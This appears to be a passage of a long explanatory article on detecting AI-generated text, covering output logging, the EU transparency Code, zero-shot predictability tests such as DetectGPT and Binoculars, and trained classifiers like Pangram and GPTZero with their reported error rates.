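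Storing hashes instead of text would make the database less revealing. A hash of a whole answer is of little use, because changing one comma changes the hash. The provider could instead hash every run of eight consecutive words and look for texts that share several runs, but someone who replaced every eighth word would leave no run intact. A 375-word answer also has 368 such runs, and at eight bytes each, their hashes take up more space than the answer itself unless the provider keeps only a sample. Anyone who obtained the hashes could test guesses about what the database contains, unless the provider computed them with a secret key.

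Meaning vectors are better at matching reworded text, but they reveal more because they represent what a text is about. Someone who stole them could compute the vector for "a letter telling my employer that I have cancer" and look for entries close to it. Xiang and colleagues point out that vectors still require access controls and are also subject to deletion requests. To delete a user's vectors, the provider must record whose they are, which makes the database less anonymous.

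A watermark could reduce the need for similarity searches. Puccetti cites work by Li and colleagues (2024) that combines logging with a watermark identifying the user who requested the text. A watermark could instead carry a record number, and 30 bits is enough to number a billion outputs. The provider would then look up one entry instead of comparing the text with a billion, but the number would be lost if a paraphrase destroyed the watermark.

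### What the EU Code says about logging

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, makes logging optional. It also covers fingerprinting, in which the provider stores a condensed description of each output. According to the Code, logging may suit text, and fingerprinting may suit sound and images. The first draft required one or the other "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

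A provider that signs the Code can't rely on logging or fingerprinting alone. If it uses either, it must follow these rules:

- It may record only output data, and the Code creates no general commitment to keep prompts.
- It must tell users what it logs and give them control over what it stores and for how long.
- It must limit the storage period and delete the logs once they have served their purpose.

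The first rule conflicts with the suggestion to store prompts alongside outputs. The second severely weakens the method as a check on cheating, because a student who plans to hand in a model's essay can turn logging off. Since logging is optional, the Code creates no legal duty that providers could cite to refuse a deletion request. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Code doesn't explain in detail how logging or fingerprinting should work.

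To protect people who submit text for checking, the Code also requires providers to delete the text immediately after the check and encourages them to ask only for a derivative that doesn't reveal the text's meaning. Hashes of word runs might qualify, but a meaning vector would not. *VOW* (2026) describes a way to check for a watermark without showing the text to the provider. Doing the same for a database search would take much more computation, because the server would have to process every entry; skipping any would reveal something about the query.

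### Does any provider offer such a search?

As of December 2026, no major provider is known to offer a search of its stored text outputs to teachers, publishers or the public. Anthropic lists watermarks and C2PA credentials, which are signed records attached to files, as techniques for marking Claude's output. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes signed credentials, watermarks and a public verification tool. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* explains that the tool looks for signals in the uploaded file. It can therefore miss a file that has lost its signals, even if OpenAI still has the original.

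Providers could still search their own logs privately. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a company sued over a harmful text could use its records to show that its model hadn't produced it. The company would need complete records for the relevant period, and the search could still miss a paraphrase.

A school can avoid many of these difficulties by running its own system. Puccetti expects more schools to use self-contained writing assistants whose logs teachers can read. With 1,000 students and 100 outputs each, the database would have only 100,000 entries, so keeping the overall false positive rate at 1% would allow each entry a one in 10 million chance of a false match. Students would know about the logging in advance, and teachers could see the prompts as well as the answers. Such a system can't find text from another chatbot that a student uses at home, so it is best suited to supervised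 work.

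## Testing how predictable a text is

If no provider will check a text for a watermark or search its records, anyone who can download a language model can still run a zero-shot test of how predictable the text is:

1. Choose a scoring model. It is usually an open one, because most tests need the probability of every possible token.
2. Run the text through the model and record the probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
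3. Combine the probabilities into a single statistic.
4. Compare the statistic with a threshold set on human texts that the same model has scored.

### Why generated text tends to be predictable

Suppose a weather report has 100 words, and for each word the model gives "grey", "overcast" and "damp" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. If the model writes the report, the average log-probability is about −0.90. If the people from the earlier example write it, choosing the three words 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, the average is about −1.26. Over 100 words, the total log-probabilities differ by about 36, while the standard deviation of the model's total is less than 6.

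Perplexity expresses the same average on another scale:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. The model's reports have a perplexity of about 2.5, and the human ones about 3.5. A perplexity of 2.5 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

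Training fits a model to human writing, so human text should on average be about as predictable as the model's own probabilities imply. Much of the gap in predictability between human and machine text comes from how developers adjust the model and its output. Low temperature, top-k and top-p sampling all favor likely tokens, and Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, based their tests on the assumption that most systems sample this way. Training on human feedback may have a similar effect. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, suggest this is one reason they could detect ChatGPT's text more easily than GPT-3's. They also argue that a model reproduces the habits of people in general, while an individual writer tries to express a particular meaning and has no special preference for likely words.

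### Probability and rank

The simplest statistic is the average log-probability of the text's tokens, but it doesn't account for some passages having more plausible continuations than others. A token with a probability of 0.05 may be the most likely candidate at the start of a story but a very odd one in the middle of a proverb. The token's rank among the model's candidates accounts for this, since the most likely token has rank 1 however small its probability is.

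GLTR shows these ranks to a human reader. It colors a word green if it is among the model's ten most likely, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Gehrmann and colleagues tested the idea on 150 machine-written articles (from GPT-2 and the *Washington Post*'s automated reporting system) and 150 human texts (from children's books, the *New York Times* and scientific abstracts). With a small version of GPT-2 as the scoring model, a simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.71 using average probability and 0.87 using the share of words in each color band. In a separate study, the display raised 35 students' accuracy from 54% to 72%.

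Rank also discards information, because a second-ranked token with a probability of 0.49 counts the same as one with a probability of 0.001. Neither statistic accounts for how probable a text of this kind should be.

### Comparing a text with altered versions

DetectGPT compares a text's probability with that of slightly altered copies. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model's own text tends to lie near a local peak of probability, so small changes usually make it less probable. Changes to human text can raise or lower its probability. In the weather report, replacing "grey" with either of the other words lowers the log-probability, while replacing "damp" raises it.

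The software removes two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. It does this about 100 times to produce altered versions $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_k$, and computes

$$d = \ln p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p(\tilde{x}_i).$$

It then divides $d$ by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities. An unusual subject makes both the original and the altered versions less probable, so its effect largely cancels out.

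DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95 on news articles from GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier statistic. On Wikipedia passages from the same model, DetectGPT raised the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.79.

DetectGPT is slow, because the scoring model has to process every altered version. It also depends heavily on scoring the text with the model that wrote it. When Bao and colleagues used a substitute to score text from GPT-4, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.82 for average log-probability.

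### Comparing each token with its alternatives

Fast-DetectGPT needs no altered versions. The scoring model already computes a probability for every token that could have appeared at each position. The software can therefore calculate the average log-probability of a token drawn at position $j$, and its variance:

$$\mu_j = \sum_v p_j(v)\ln p_j(v), \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \sum_v p_j(v)\,(\ln p_j(v))^2 - \mu_j^2$$

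The score measures how far the actual text lies above or below that average:

$$d = \frac{\sum_j \left(\ln p_j(x_j) - \mu_j\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}}$$

For the weather word, $\mu$ is −0.90 and $\sigma$ is 0.56. The likely word "grey" scores (−0.51 + 0.90)/0.56, or about 0.69. "Overcast" scores −0.55, and the unlikely word "damp" scores −2.50. One word is weak evidence, but the average score grows with the square root of the length. The table shows the average score for a report of 100 such words, when the scoring model always uses the original probabilities:

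| Writer | "grey" / "overcast" / "damp" | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Model at temperature 0.5 | 78% / 20% / 2% | 3.8 |
| Model at temperature 1 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0 |
| Model at temperature 2 | 47% / 33% / 19% | −3.4 |
| People in the example | 40% / 30% / 30% | −6.4 |

Bao and colleagues found that machine text typically scored around 3 and human text around 0. Text drawn from the same distribution used to score it would average 0, so a typical score of 3 implies that the tokens came from a sharper one. The test therefore depends on sampling settings that its user usually doesn't know.

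The method took about four minutes on a set of news articles that took DetectGPT 22 hours. Bao and colleagues tested it on news, stories and biomedical answers, using two older open models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, to score the text. Its average AUROC was 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4. It detected 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a 1% false positive rate, but detecting 89% of GPT-4's stories required a false positive rate of nearly 10%. They generated only 150 samples for each kind of text and model. If the human set was the same size, a 1% false positive rate means one or two human stories were misclassified, so the 87% is a rough figure.

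### Why the prompt matters

The tester usually doesn't know what prompt the model received, and this can make machine text look much less predictable than it was when the model wrote it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this "the capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Given that request, words such as "capybara" and "black holes" are unsurprising. Without the request, their scoring model gave the answer a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text, so a simple perplexity test would have classified it as human. Human text can also look machine-written when the prompt makes it predictable, as when a person continues "1, 2, 3," with "4, 5, 6".

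Their test, Binoculars, uses a second model to estimate how surprising a text should be. Cross-perplexity measures how surprising the second model's choices would be to the scoring model, on average, at each position in the same text. If $p_i$ is the scoring model's distribution at position $i$ and $q_i$ is the second model's,

$$\ln \mathrm{XPPL} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_v q_i(v)\ln p_i(v), \qquad B = \frac{\ln \mathrm{PPL}}{\ln \mathrm{XPPL}}.$$

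A low $B$ indicates machine writing. If the second model gives "grey", "overcast" and "damp" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the log cross-perplexity is 1.08. "Grey" then scores 0.51/1.08 = 0.47, and "damp" scores 2.14.

The capybara text could have continued in many ways at most points, so its log cross-perplexity was also high, at about 3.0. Dividing its log perplexity of 2.20 by 3.0 gives 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified the text as machine-written. The division only partly solves the problem, because the word "capybara" still makes the text look more human if both models give some other animal a high probability.

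Fast-DetectGPT can also use a second model to compute the expected log-probability. With the same pair of models, it uses the same two quantities as Binoculars, but it subtracts one from the other, while Binoculars divides them. This probably explains why their results are often close.

Hans and colleagues used two versions of Falcon, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They reported that Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The human samples were too small to establish such a low rate. The news set contained 2,500 human texts, so even zero false positives would show only that the rate is probably below 0.12%. In a later check with newer models, Binoculars missed 4 of 129 texts from Gemini and 75 of 129 from GPT-4.

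Another way to deal with an unknown prompt is to guess one. Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, put the instruction "Make this text more formal and professional:" before each text and measured how much it raised the text's log-probability. With each of three scoring models, this increase separated human from machine text better than log-probability alone. Their final detector learns its prompts from labelled texts, so it is a trained classifier.

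### Learning how to score the tokens

People and models can choose words differently and still have the same average log-probability. Suppose people wrote "grey" 76% of the time, "overcast" 4% and "damp" 20%. The average log-probability of their words would be −0.90, the same as the model's. Fast-DetectGPT's average score would then be zero for both, even though the model uses "overcast" 30% of the time.

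AdaDetectGPT, by Zhou and colleagues, addresses this by replacing $\ln p$ in Fast-DetectGPT's formula with $w(\ln p)$, where $w$ is a curve learned from data. In the example, a curve that gave mid-range probabilities the highest score would separate the two sources. The software finds the curve by solving a system of linear equations, usually in under a minute.

Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average false positive rate can exceed that of the best curve of this type, and the limit shrinks as the number of human training texts grows. The best curve may still have a high false positive rate, so this doesn't guarantee few false accusations. The proof also assumes that the scoring model is the one whose text is being detected.

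AdaDetectGPT is only loosely "zero-shot", because to learn the curve it needs a collection of texts known to be written by humans. It is still much closer to Fast-DetectGPT than to an ordinary trained classifier, since it learns only how to weigh probabilities and can't pick up vocabulary or subject matter.

The improvement is substantial only when the tester has the right model. When the model that wrote the stories also scored them, the average AUROC rose from 0.889 to 0.923. For closed models, Zhou and colleagues used two versions of Google's Gemma 2 instead:

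| Method | AUROC, GPT-4o | AUROC, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.728 | 0.689 |
| Binoculars | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| AdaDetectGPT | 0.959 | 0.948 |

These results are averages over news, stories, reviews and essays. The result for Claude is far better than the 55% AUROC for Binoculars that Geng and Poibeau cite, so a detector's performance on a company's models can vary widely between tests.

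### Choosing the scoring model

Detection can work much better when the model that wrote a text also scores it. On news articles written by Llama 2, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.93 when Llama 2 scored them and 0.70 when Bao and colleagues used GPT-J and GPT-Neo instead. They suspect that the training data of these two models overlapped too little with Llama 2's.

A newer or larger substitute model isn't necessarily better. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, some with fewer than 150 million parameters, give machine text lower perplexity than human text. Bao and colleagues compared three scoring models on text from GPT-3. The smallest, GPT-2, gave the best result on biomedical answers, while the largest gave the best result on stories.

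The scoring model also needs enough training data in the language of the text. Hans and colleagues found that, in languages scarce in Falcon's training data, Binoculars rarely flagged human text but often missed machine text. They expect a stronger multilingual pair of models to do better.

*Glimpse* (2024) describes how to run Fast-DetectGPT with a closed model when the service reveals the probabilities of only a few likely tokens. The software estimates the rest of the distribution and then runs the test as usual. The method doesn't work if the service reveals no probabilities.

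Some tests don't use probabilities. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *DSIPA*, have a language model rewrite a text in a neutral tone and measure how much its emotional content changes. They expect machine text to change less because it tends to be emotionally even already. They tested the method on closed models including GPT-5.2 and reported improvements of up to 49.89% in F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. Readers can't tell from this best-case figure how many human texts the method would flag.

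The practical choice is to try several scoring models on texts similar to those in question, each with its own threshold.

### Results on newer models

Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, each rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts that predated ChatGPT (*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, October 2026). At a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model.

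Human text that a model has rewritten is hard to detect, because much of the content and some of the wording come from a person. In Perrone and Romano's test, Fast-DetectGPT detected text that models had composed about three times as often as human text that models had rewritten. Nakajima and Mizuno's result is therefore a reason not to use these tests on polished abstracts, but it is weaker evidence about essays that a model writes from scratch.

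Their 23 models include GPT-5 and several successors, which can reason before answering. In principle, reasoning makes the capybara problem worse, because the model writes its answer after a long text that the tester never sees. But the tests also failed on rewrites by GPT-4, which doesn't reason before answering, so reasoning isn't needed to explain the failure.

Jiang and colleagues compared zero-shot tests on two benchmarks, EvoBench and a part of RAID limited to seven models trained to follow instructions. The table gives average detection rates at a 5% false positive rate:

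| Method | EvoBench | RAID |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 49.3% | 8.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 30.1% | 24.9% |
| Binoculars | 33.4% | 37.1% |

The simplest statistic was the best of the three on EvoBench and the worst on RAID. This may be because correcting for how predictable a text should be can discard useful evidence. On EvoBench's creative writing, the average entropy of the scoring model's predictions, which ignores the word actually chosen at each position, detected 86% of machine texts, while Binoculars detected 51%. In texts like these, the generating model's earlier words probably make the next word easy to guess, and Binoculars corrects for this as if it were due to the subject.

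Results can vary as much between test sets as between methods. *DetectZoo* (2026) includes two sets of news texts from GPT-4o, and Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.60 on one and 0.92 on the other. For stories, the figures were 0.83 and 0.99. A published score is therefore a poor guide to performance on another test set, even if the model and the genre are the same.

### Famous and formulaic text

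A scoring model may have seen a famous text so often in training that it can almost recite it. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 well-known texts, all by people, and it classified three as machine-written. The table shows those three and three of the others:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Binoculars score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.76 | Machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 0.81 | Machine |
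| Extract from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 0.85 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 0.92 | Human |
| First chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* | 2.72 | 0.99 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love with You", an unreleased Bob Dylan song | 3.30 | 1.01 | Human |

Dividing by cross-perplexity doesn't reliably correct for memorised text. Suppose both models give the right word a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative 0.05. The expected surprise over both words is 0.20, but the right word's surprise is only 0.05, so the score is 0.26. In a memorised text, the right word comes up nearly every time, so the score stays low. A checker should remove long quotations before scoring an essay, and search the web for any passage with an exceptionally low score.

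Formulaic prose causes a similar error, even when the model hasn't memorised it. Contracts, methods sections and encyclopedia entries follow conventions that leave little choice of words, so a human version can be as predictable as a machine one. This may be why a single threshold flagged so many human Wikipedia passages in Janga and Zhan's test. The plain vocabulary of some second-language writers could cause the same error.

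Correcting for expected predictability doesn't always help here either. On recipes in RAID, Jiang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.77 for average log-probability, but only 0.50 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.54 for Binoculars, hardly better than guessing.

### Short passages and unusual sampling

In the weather example, text written by a model at temperature 0.5 has an average Fast-DetectGPT score of 3.8 over 100 words but only 1.2 over ten. Chance often moves a score by 1, so ten words are far too few for a reliable test. The texts in EvoBench's "harmful" category are short, and the six zero-shot tests that Jiang and colleagues ran on them detected only 5–8% at a 5% false positive rate, which means they were barely more likely to flag a machine text than a human one.

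In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of length without using a scoring model. They compressed texts with gzip, a common program that shortens files by exploiting repetition. Machine text was more compressible on average, but when they compared texts by length, the difference became clear only after about 20 sentences. The difference was also smaller between social media posts from Reddit and those from Moltbook, a site populated by AI agents.

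High temperatures make machine text look more human, as the weather table shows. Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT worked well at a temperature of 0.8 and with common top-k and top-p settings, but all of these favor likely tokens, so the results don't show that the test would work at a temperature above 1. In the extreme case, Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on random sequences of tokens, and it confidently classified them as human, with an average score of about 1.35. A person would immediately recognise such text as nonsense, so anyone who raises the temperature to avoid detection has to keep it low enough for the text to make sense.

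A change of style had much less effect. When Hans and colleagues told Llama 2 to write like a pirate, the share of its texts that Binoculars missed rose by only one percentage point.

Zero-shot tests may be less suited to models that don't write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a masked text and fills in tokens over several passes, so its tokens may not be the ones a left-to-right model would rate as likely. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) tested one such model, LLaDA, at temperature zero. LLaDA's paraphrases had an average perplexity of 44.6, close to the 43.0 of the human originals. Paraphrases by Llama, a left-to-right model, averaged 18.4. But when the two models wrote scientific abstracts, LLaDA's were more predictable, with a perplexity of 17.3 against Llama's 25.3.

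## Training a classifier on human and machine text

A zero-shot test reduces a text to one statistic and ignores most of what makes machine prose recognisable. A trained classifier can use any pattern that separates its human examples from its machine ones, including favorite words, sentence rhythm and the way an argument unfolds. It can also pick up patterns that have nothing to do with authorship, so most of the work lies in choosing the examples:

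1. Collect human texts from before chatbots, in as many genres as the detector will face.
2. Have several language models write a counterpart to each text, on the same subject and of the same length.
3. Fine-tune a language model on both sets, so that it outputs a probability that a machine wrote the text.
4. Test it on models and subjects that were absent from training.
5. Set the threshold on separate human texts.
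6. Repeat the process as new models appear.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model that already represents language well. The network turns a text into a list of numbers $h$, and a final layer converts the list into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and $b$, and usually the rest of the network too, to reduce a penalty, which is $-\ln p$ for a machine text and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a human one. For a machine text, the penalty is 0.11 if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1.

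### What a classifier learns from unmatched texts

Suppose someone trains a classifier on a million restaurant reviews written by people and a million history essays written by a language model. The classifier could separate the two sets perfectly by checking whether a text mentions food, but it would then flag history essays written by students as machine text.

Real collections contain subtler versions of this flaw. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the commercial detector of that name, gives examples from public data. In one set of scientific papers, the human texts were all in lowercase, with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the machine texts had normal capitals and spacing. In another collection, a human answer had stray spaces and an emoticon, and a machine answer lacked a space after a full stop. A classifier trained on the first set might learn to treat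 capital letters as a sign of machine text. Testing it on more texts from that set wouldn't reveal the problem, because they have the same flaw.

Cleaning the text removes differences in formatting, but not in subject, length or level of sophistication. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes using "mirror prompts" to match these. For a human review, the prompt gives the name of the business, the star rating and the approximate number of words. For a student essay, the software first asks a model for a suitable title, then for an essay of the same length with that title. Some prompts also include the opening sentences of the human text for the model to continue, which brings its style closer to the original and makes the two versions harder to tell apart.

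The builders still have to remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay" from the machine text, or the classifier will rely on little else. Once the training texts have been prepared, their subject is no longer a clue. This suits a detector used in schools, because students usually have to write on the subject their teacher sets.

### OpenAI's classifier and what came after it

OpenAI released a classifier for machine text in January 2023. It reported that, on a set of difficult English texts, the classifier flagged 26% of the machine-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones. A flag therefore multiplied the odds that a text was machine-written by only 2.9. At those rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 texts were machine-written, the classifier would correctly flag 260 texts and wrongly flag 810. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

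The failure shaped opinion for years. According to Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate*, school administrators concluded that if OpenAI couldn't detect machine text, probably nobody could. Pangram sells a detector, so it has an interest in telling this story, but the low error rates in later independent tests show that the conclusion was wrong.

Detector builders changed their methods after 2023. The original GPTZero, as Emi and Spero describe it, measured perplexity and "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies across a text. The current version is a neural network trained on labelled examples. Training sets also grew to millions of documents, and builders began to choose examples based on their classifiers' mistakes. Machine text may also have become easier to recognise, because chatbots share habits such as overusing "delve" and "it is important to note". Nobody has measured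 how much each change helped detection.

### How Pangram reduced false positives

Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including 15 million reviews and 7 million book texts. Generating a machine-written mirror of each would have cost too much, and accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per genre anyway. It still didn't exceed 98% with a million examples in total.

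This happens because most texts in a random training sample are easy to classify, and easy texts change the classifier little. Each text changes the final layer in proportion to the gap between the classifier's output and the correct label. A machine text (label 1) that scores 0.999 has a gap of 0.001, while a human text (label 0) that scores 0.95 has a gap of 0.95 and so changes the layer 950 times as much.

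Pangram therefore searches for them, a technique known as hard negative mining:

1. Train a first classifier on about 360,000 examples, half of them mirrors.
2. Run it on the large pool of human documents and find those it wrongly flags.
3. Take up to 10,000 of these false positives from each genre, and generate a mirror for each.
4. Add both versions to the training set and train again.
5. Repeat until the classifier stops improving.

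If the builders added only the human texts in the third step, the classifier might learn that every dry encyclopedia article is human. Pairing each human article with its mirror, a machine-written article on the same subject, makes the classifier rely on some other difference.

Emi and Spero kept about 4 million human documents out of this process to measure the false positive rate:

| Human texts | First classifier | After retraining |
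|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Questions and answers | 2.52% | 0.009% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Student writing | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| All genres | 2.29% | 0.02% |

The overall figure of 0.02% is precise, unlike most rates in this field, because it is based on 4 million texts. The figure for student writing is much less certain, because the whole pool contained only 23,000 student texts.

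These rates also apply only to texts from the same sources as the training data. To test an unfamiliar genre, Emi and Spero left all email out of training and ran the classifier on the email archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Their table lists a false positive rate of zero for email after retraining, but their text reports 0.8% for the full archive. The higher figure is 40 times the overall rate, and it is the safer estimate of the 2024 classifier's false positive rate on genres missing from its training data.

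### What GPTZero and Turnitin disclose

GPTZero publishes the size of its training data but not its network's architecture. Adam and colleagues list 16 million news documents, 8 million web articles, 2.8 million encyclopedia entries and 1.25 million academic texts, but only 234,000 essays. Users can dispute a verdict, and the company groups the disputed texts to see which genres need more data. This serves the same purpose as Pangram's search for false positives, but it relies on people to notice and report errors.

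GPTZero stands out for sorting documents into human, AI and mixed, and for scoring single sentences as well as whole documents. It has finer classes for AI text that a model has reworded and for human text that a model has polished. It learns to score sentences because its training loss combines errors on the whole document with errors on each sentence. To resist evasion, GPTZero also trains on machine text that paraphrasing models and commercial rewriting services have altered.

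Turnitin, whose software many universities already use to check for plagiarism, describes the architecture and testing of its AI detector in a white paper (Turnitin, 2024). The detector has a core model for AI writing and a separate one for AI text that has been paraphrased. Its report gives the percentage of a document that AI may have written and highlights those passages. Turnitin advises teachers that the report is not "an absolute proof or disproof of AI writing".

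Vendors' comparisons are a poor basis for choosing between these products. Emi and Spero, of Pangram, ranked their company's detector first on their 1,976 test documents. Adam and colleagues at GPTZero found that their own detector came first or tied for first in every genre they tested.

### The Chicago study

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports the most detailed independent test. Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, declare no financial interest in any detector. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Average lengths ranged from 80 words for the Amazon reviews to 967 for the novel excerpts. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every text.

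The test covered Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, a detector aimed at marketing and web content. It also included an open-source classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on text from GPT-2. At a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
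| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

Zero errors in 1,992 texts suggest that the actual false positive rate is below about 0.15%. Even at that upper limit, a detector that catches 98% of machine texts would be useful where machine writing is rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts were machine-written, the detector would correctly flag 98 of them and wrongly flag about 15 human texts, so 87% of its flags would be right.

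However, the human texts may have been unusually easy to classify, because they came from public collections of novels, reviews and news, which detector companies have in abundance. In a later post, GPTZero acknowledged training on data from each of the study's genres. The study included no student essays or scientific papers.

Short texts caused more errors. Among 160 human passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% in the worst genre and GPTZero's reached 3.3%. Each genre had so few passages that one error changes the rate noticeably. Originality.ai rejected some passages without scoring them.

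Jabarian and Imas also ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. GPTZero's own test gave the opposite ranking. On 1,000 texts altered by paraphrasing and nine rewriting services, Adam and colleagues found that GPTZero detected 93.5% and Pangram 49.7%. GPTZero had been trained on output from the same list of services, which probably explains much of its lead. A detector's resistance to humanizers seems to depend heavily on which ones its builder has collected examples from.

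Rankings also change with each release. GPTZero reran the Chicago texts on its December 2025 version and reported one false positive, compared with about 14 in the original study, and a detection rate of 99.3%. eSchool News' *AI detection software varies in effectiveness* (2025) reported on a University of Maryland study in which Pangram clearly outperformed the other automated detectors. GPTZero objected that the Maryland paper left out which version of GPTZero was tested. The objection is fair, because the company keeps updating its detector.

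### A harder test in 2026

The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human set had 495 passages from before 2022, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine passages. Some came from a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and for the others the model read five passages by one of the 99 authors and imitated that author's style.

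| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain requests missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

For Pangram and GPTZero, the results for plain requests agree with the Chicago study and extend it to newer models. Originality.ai did far better than in that study, where it missed up to 37.3% of one model's texts. Giving a chatbot five samples of one's own writing to imitate takes little effort, and it reduced the detection rate. Scientific prose was by far the hardest genre to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini. The conventions of scientific writing may limit the patterns that distinguish a model's text.

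Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

Zero false positives in 495 passages would suggest a false positive rate below about 0.6% if the passages were independent. They may not be, because each author contributed five, and a detector that misjudges one passage by an author may well misjudge the others. If it always judged an author's five passages the same way, the sample would be equivalent to 99 independent texts, and the true rate could be as high as 3%. Originality.ai had 19 false positives, 16 of them in fiction, where it flagged one human passage in ten.

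Neither this test nor the Chicago study included Turnitin, the detector that many students are most likely to face, so its accuracy can't be inferred from their low error rates.

### Why performance falls on new models, genres and languages

Training teaches a classifier to separate its human examples from its machine examples, but doesn't determine how it should treat text unlike either set. If a new model's text lacks the patterns common in earlier models' text, the classifier loses those clues, and it won't use any new patterns as evidence until its builders retrain it.

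Trained classifiers can generalise poorly to both newer and older models. The RoBERTa classifier in the Chicago study was trained on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and flagged 95% of the human texts. Changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed this. On news articles its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.47, so it tended to rate human articles as more machine-like than those by current models. Adam and colleagues report that GPTZero generalises poorly to weak older models such as GPT-2.

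In a 2024 test, Pangram did much better on unfamiliar models. Emi and Spero ran it on text from seven open models that were absent from its training data, and it caught at least 99.6% of each model's texts at a 1% false positive rate. But new models often resemble old ones. One of the seven, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, whose output was in Pangram's training data.

One might expect a specialist detector for each model to work better than a single general one. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, tested this with 21 models. They fine-tuned each of 20 open models to recognise its own output, and added a detector for GPT-4.1 nano. If any of the 21 detectors claimed a text, the system called it machine-written. They also tried one detector for each family of models, such as Llama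 or Qwen. The false positive rates in the table follow from their published figures:

| Approach | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector trained on all 21 models | 99.6% | about 0.2% |
| Existing open-source detector | 88.0% | 22% |
| One detector per family (6 detectors) | 80.6% | 38% |
| One detector per model (21 detectors) | 71.3% | 61% |

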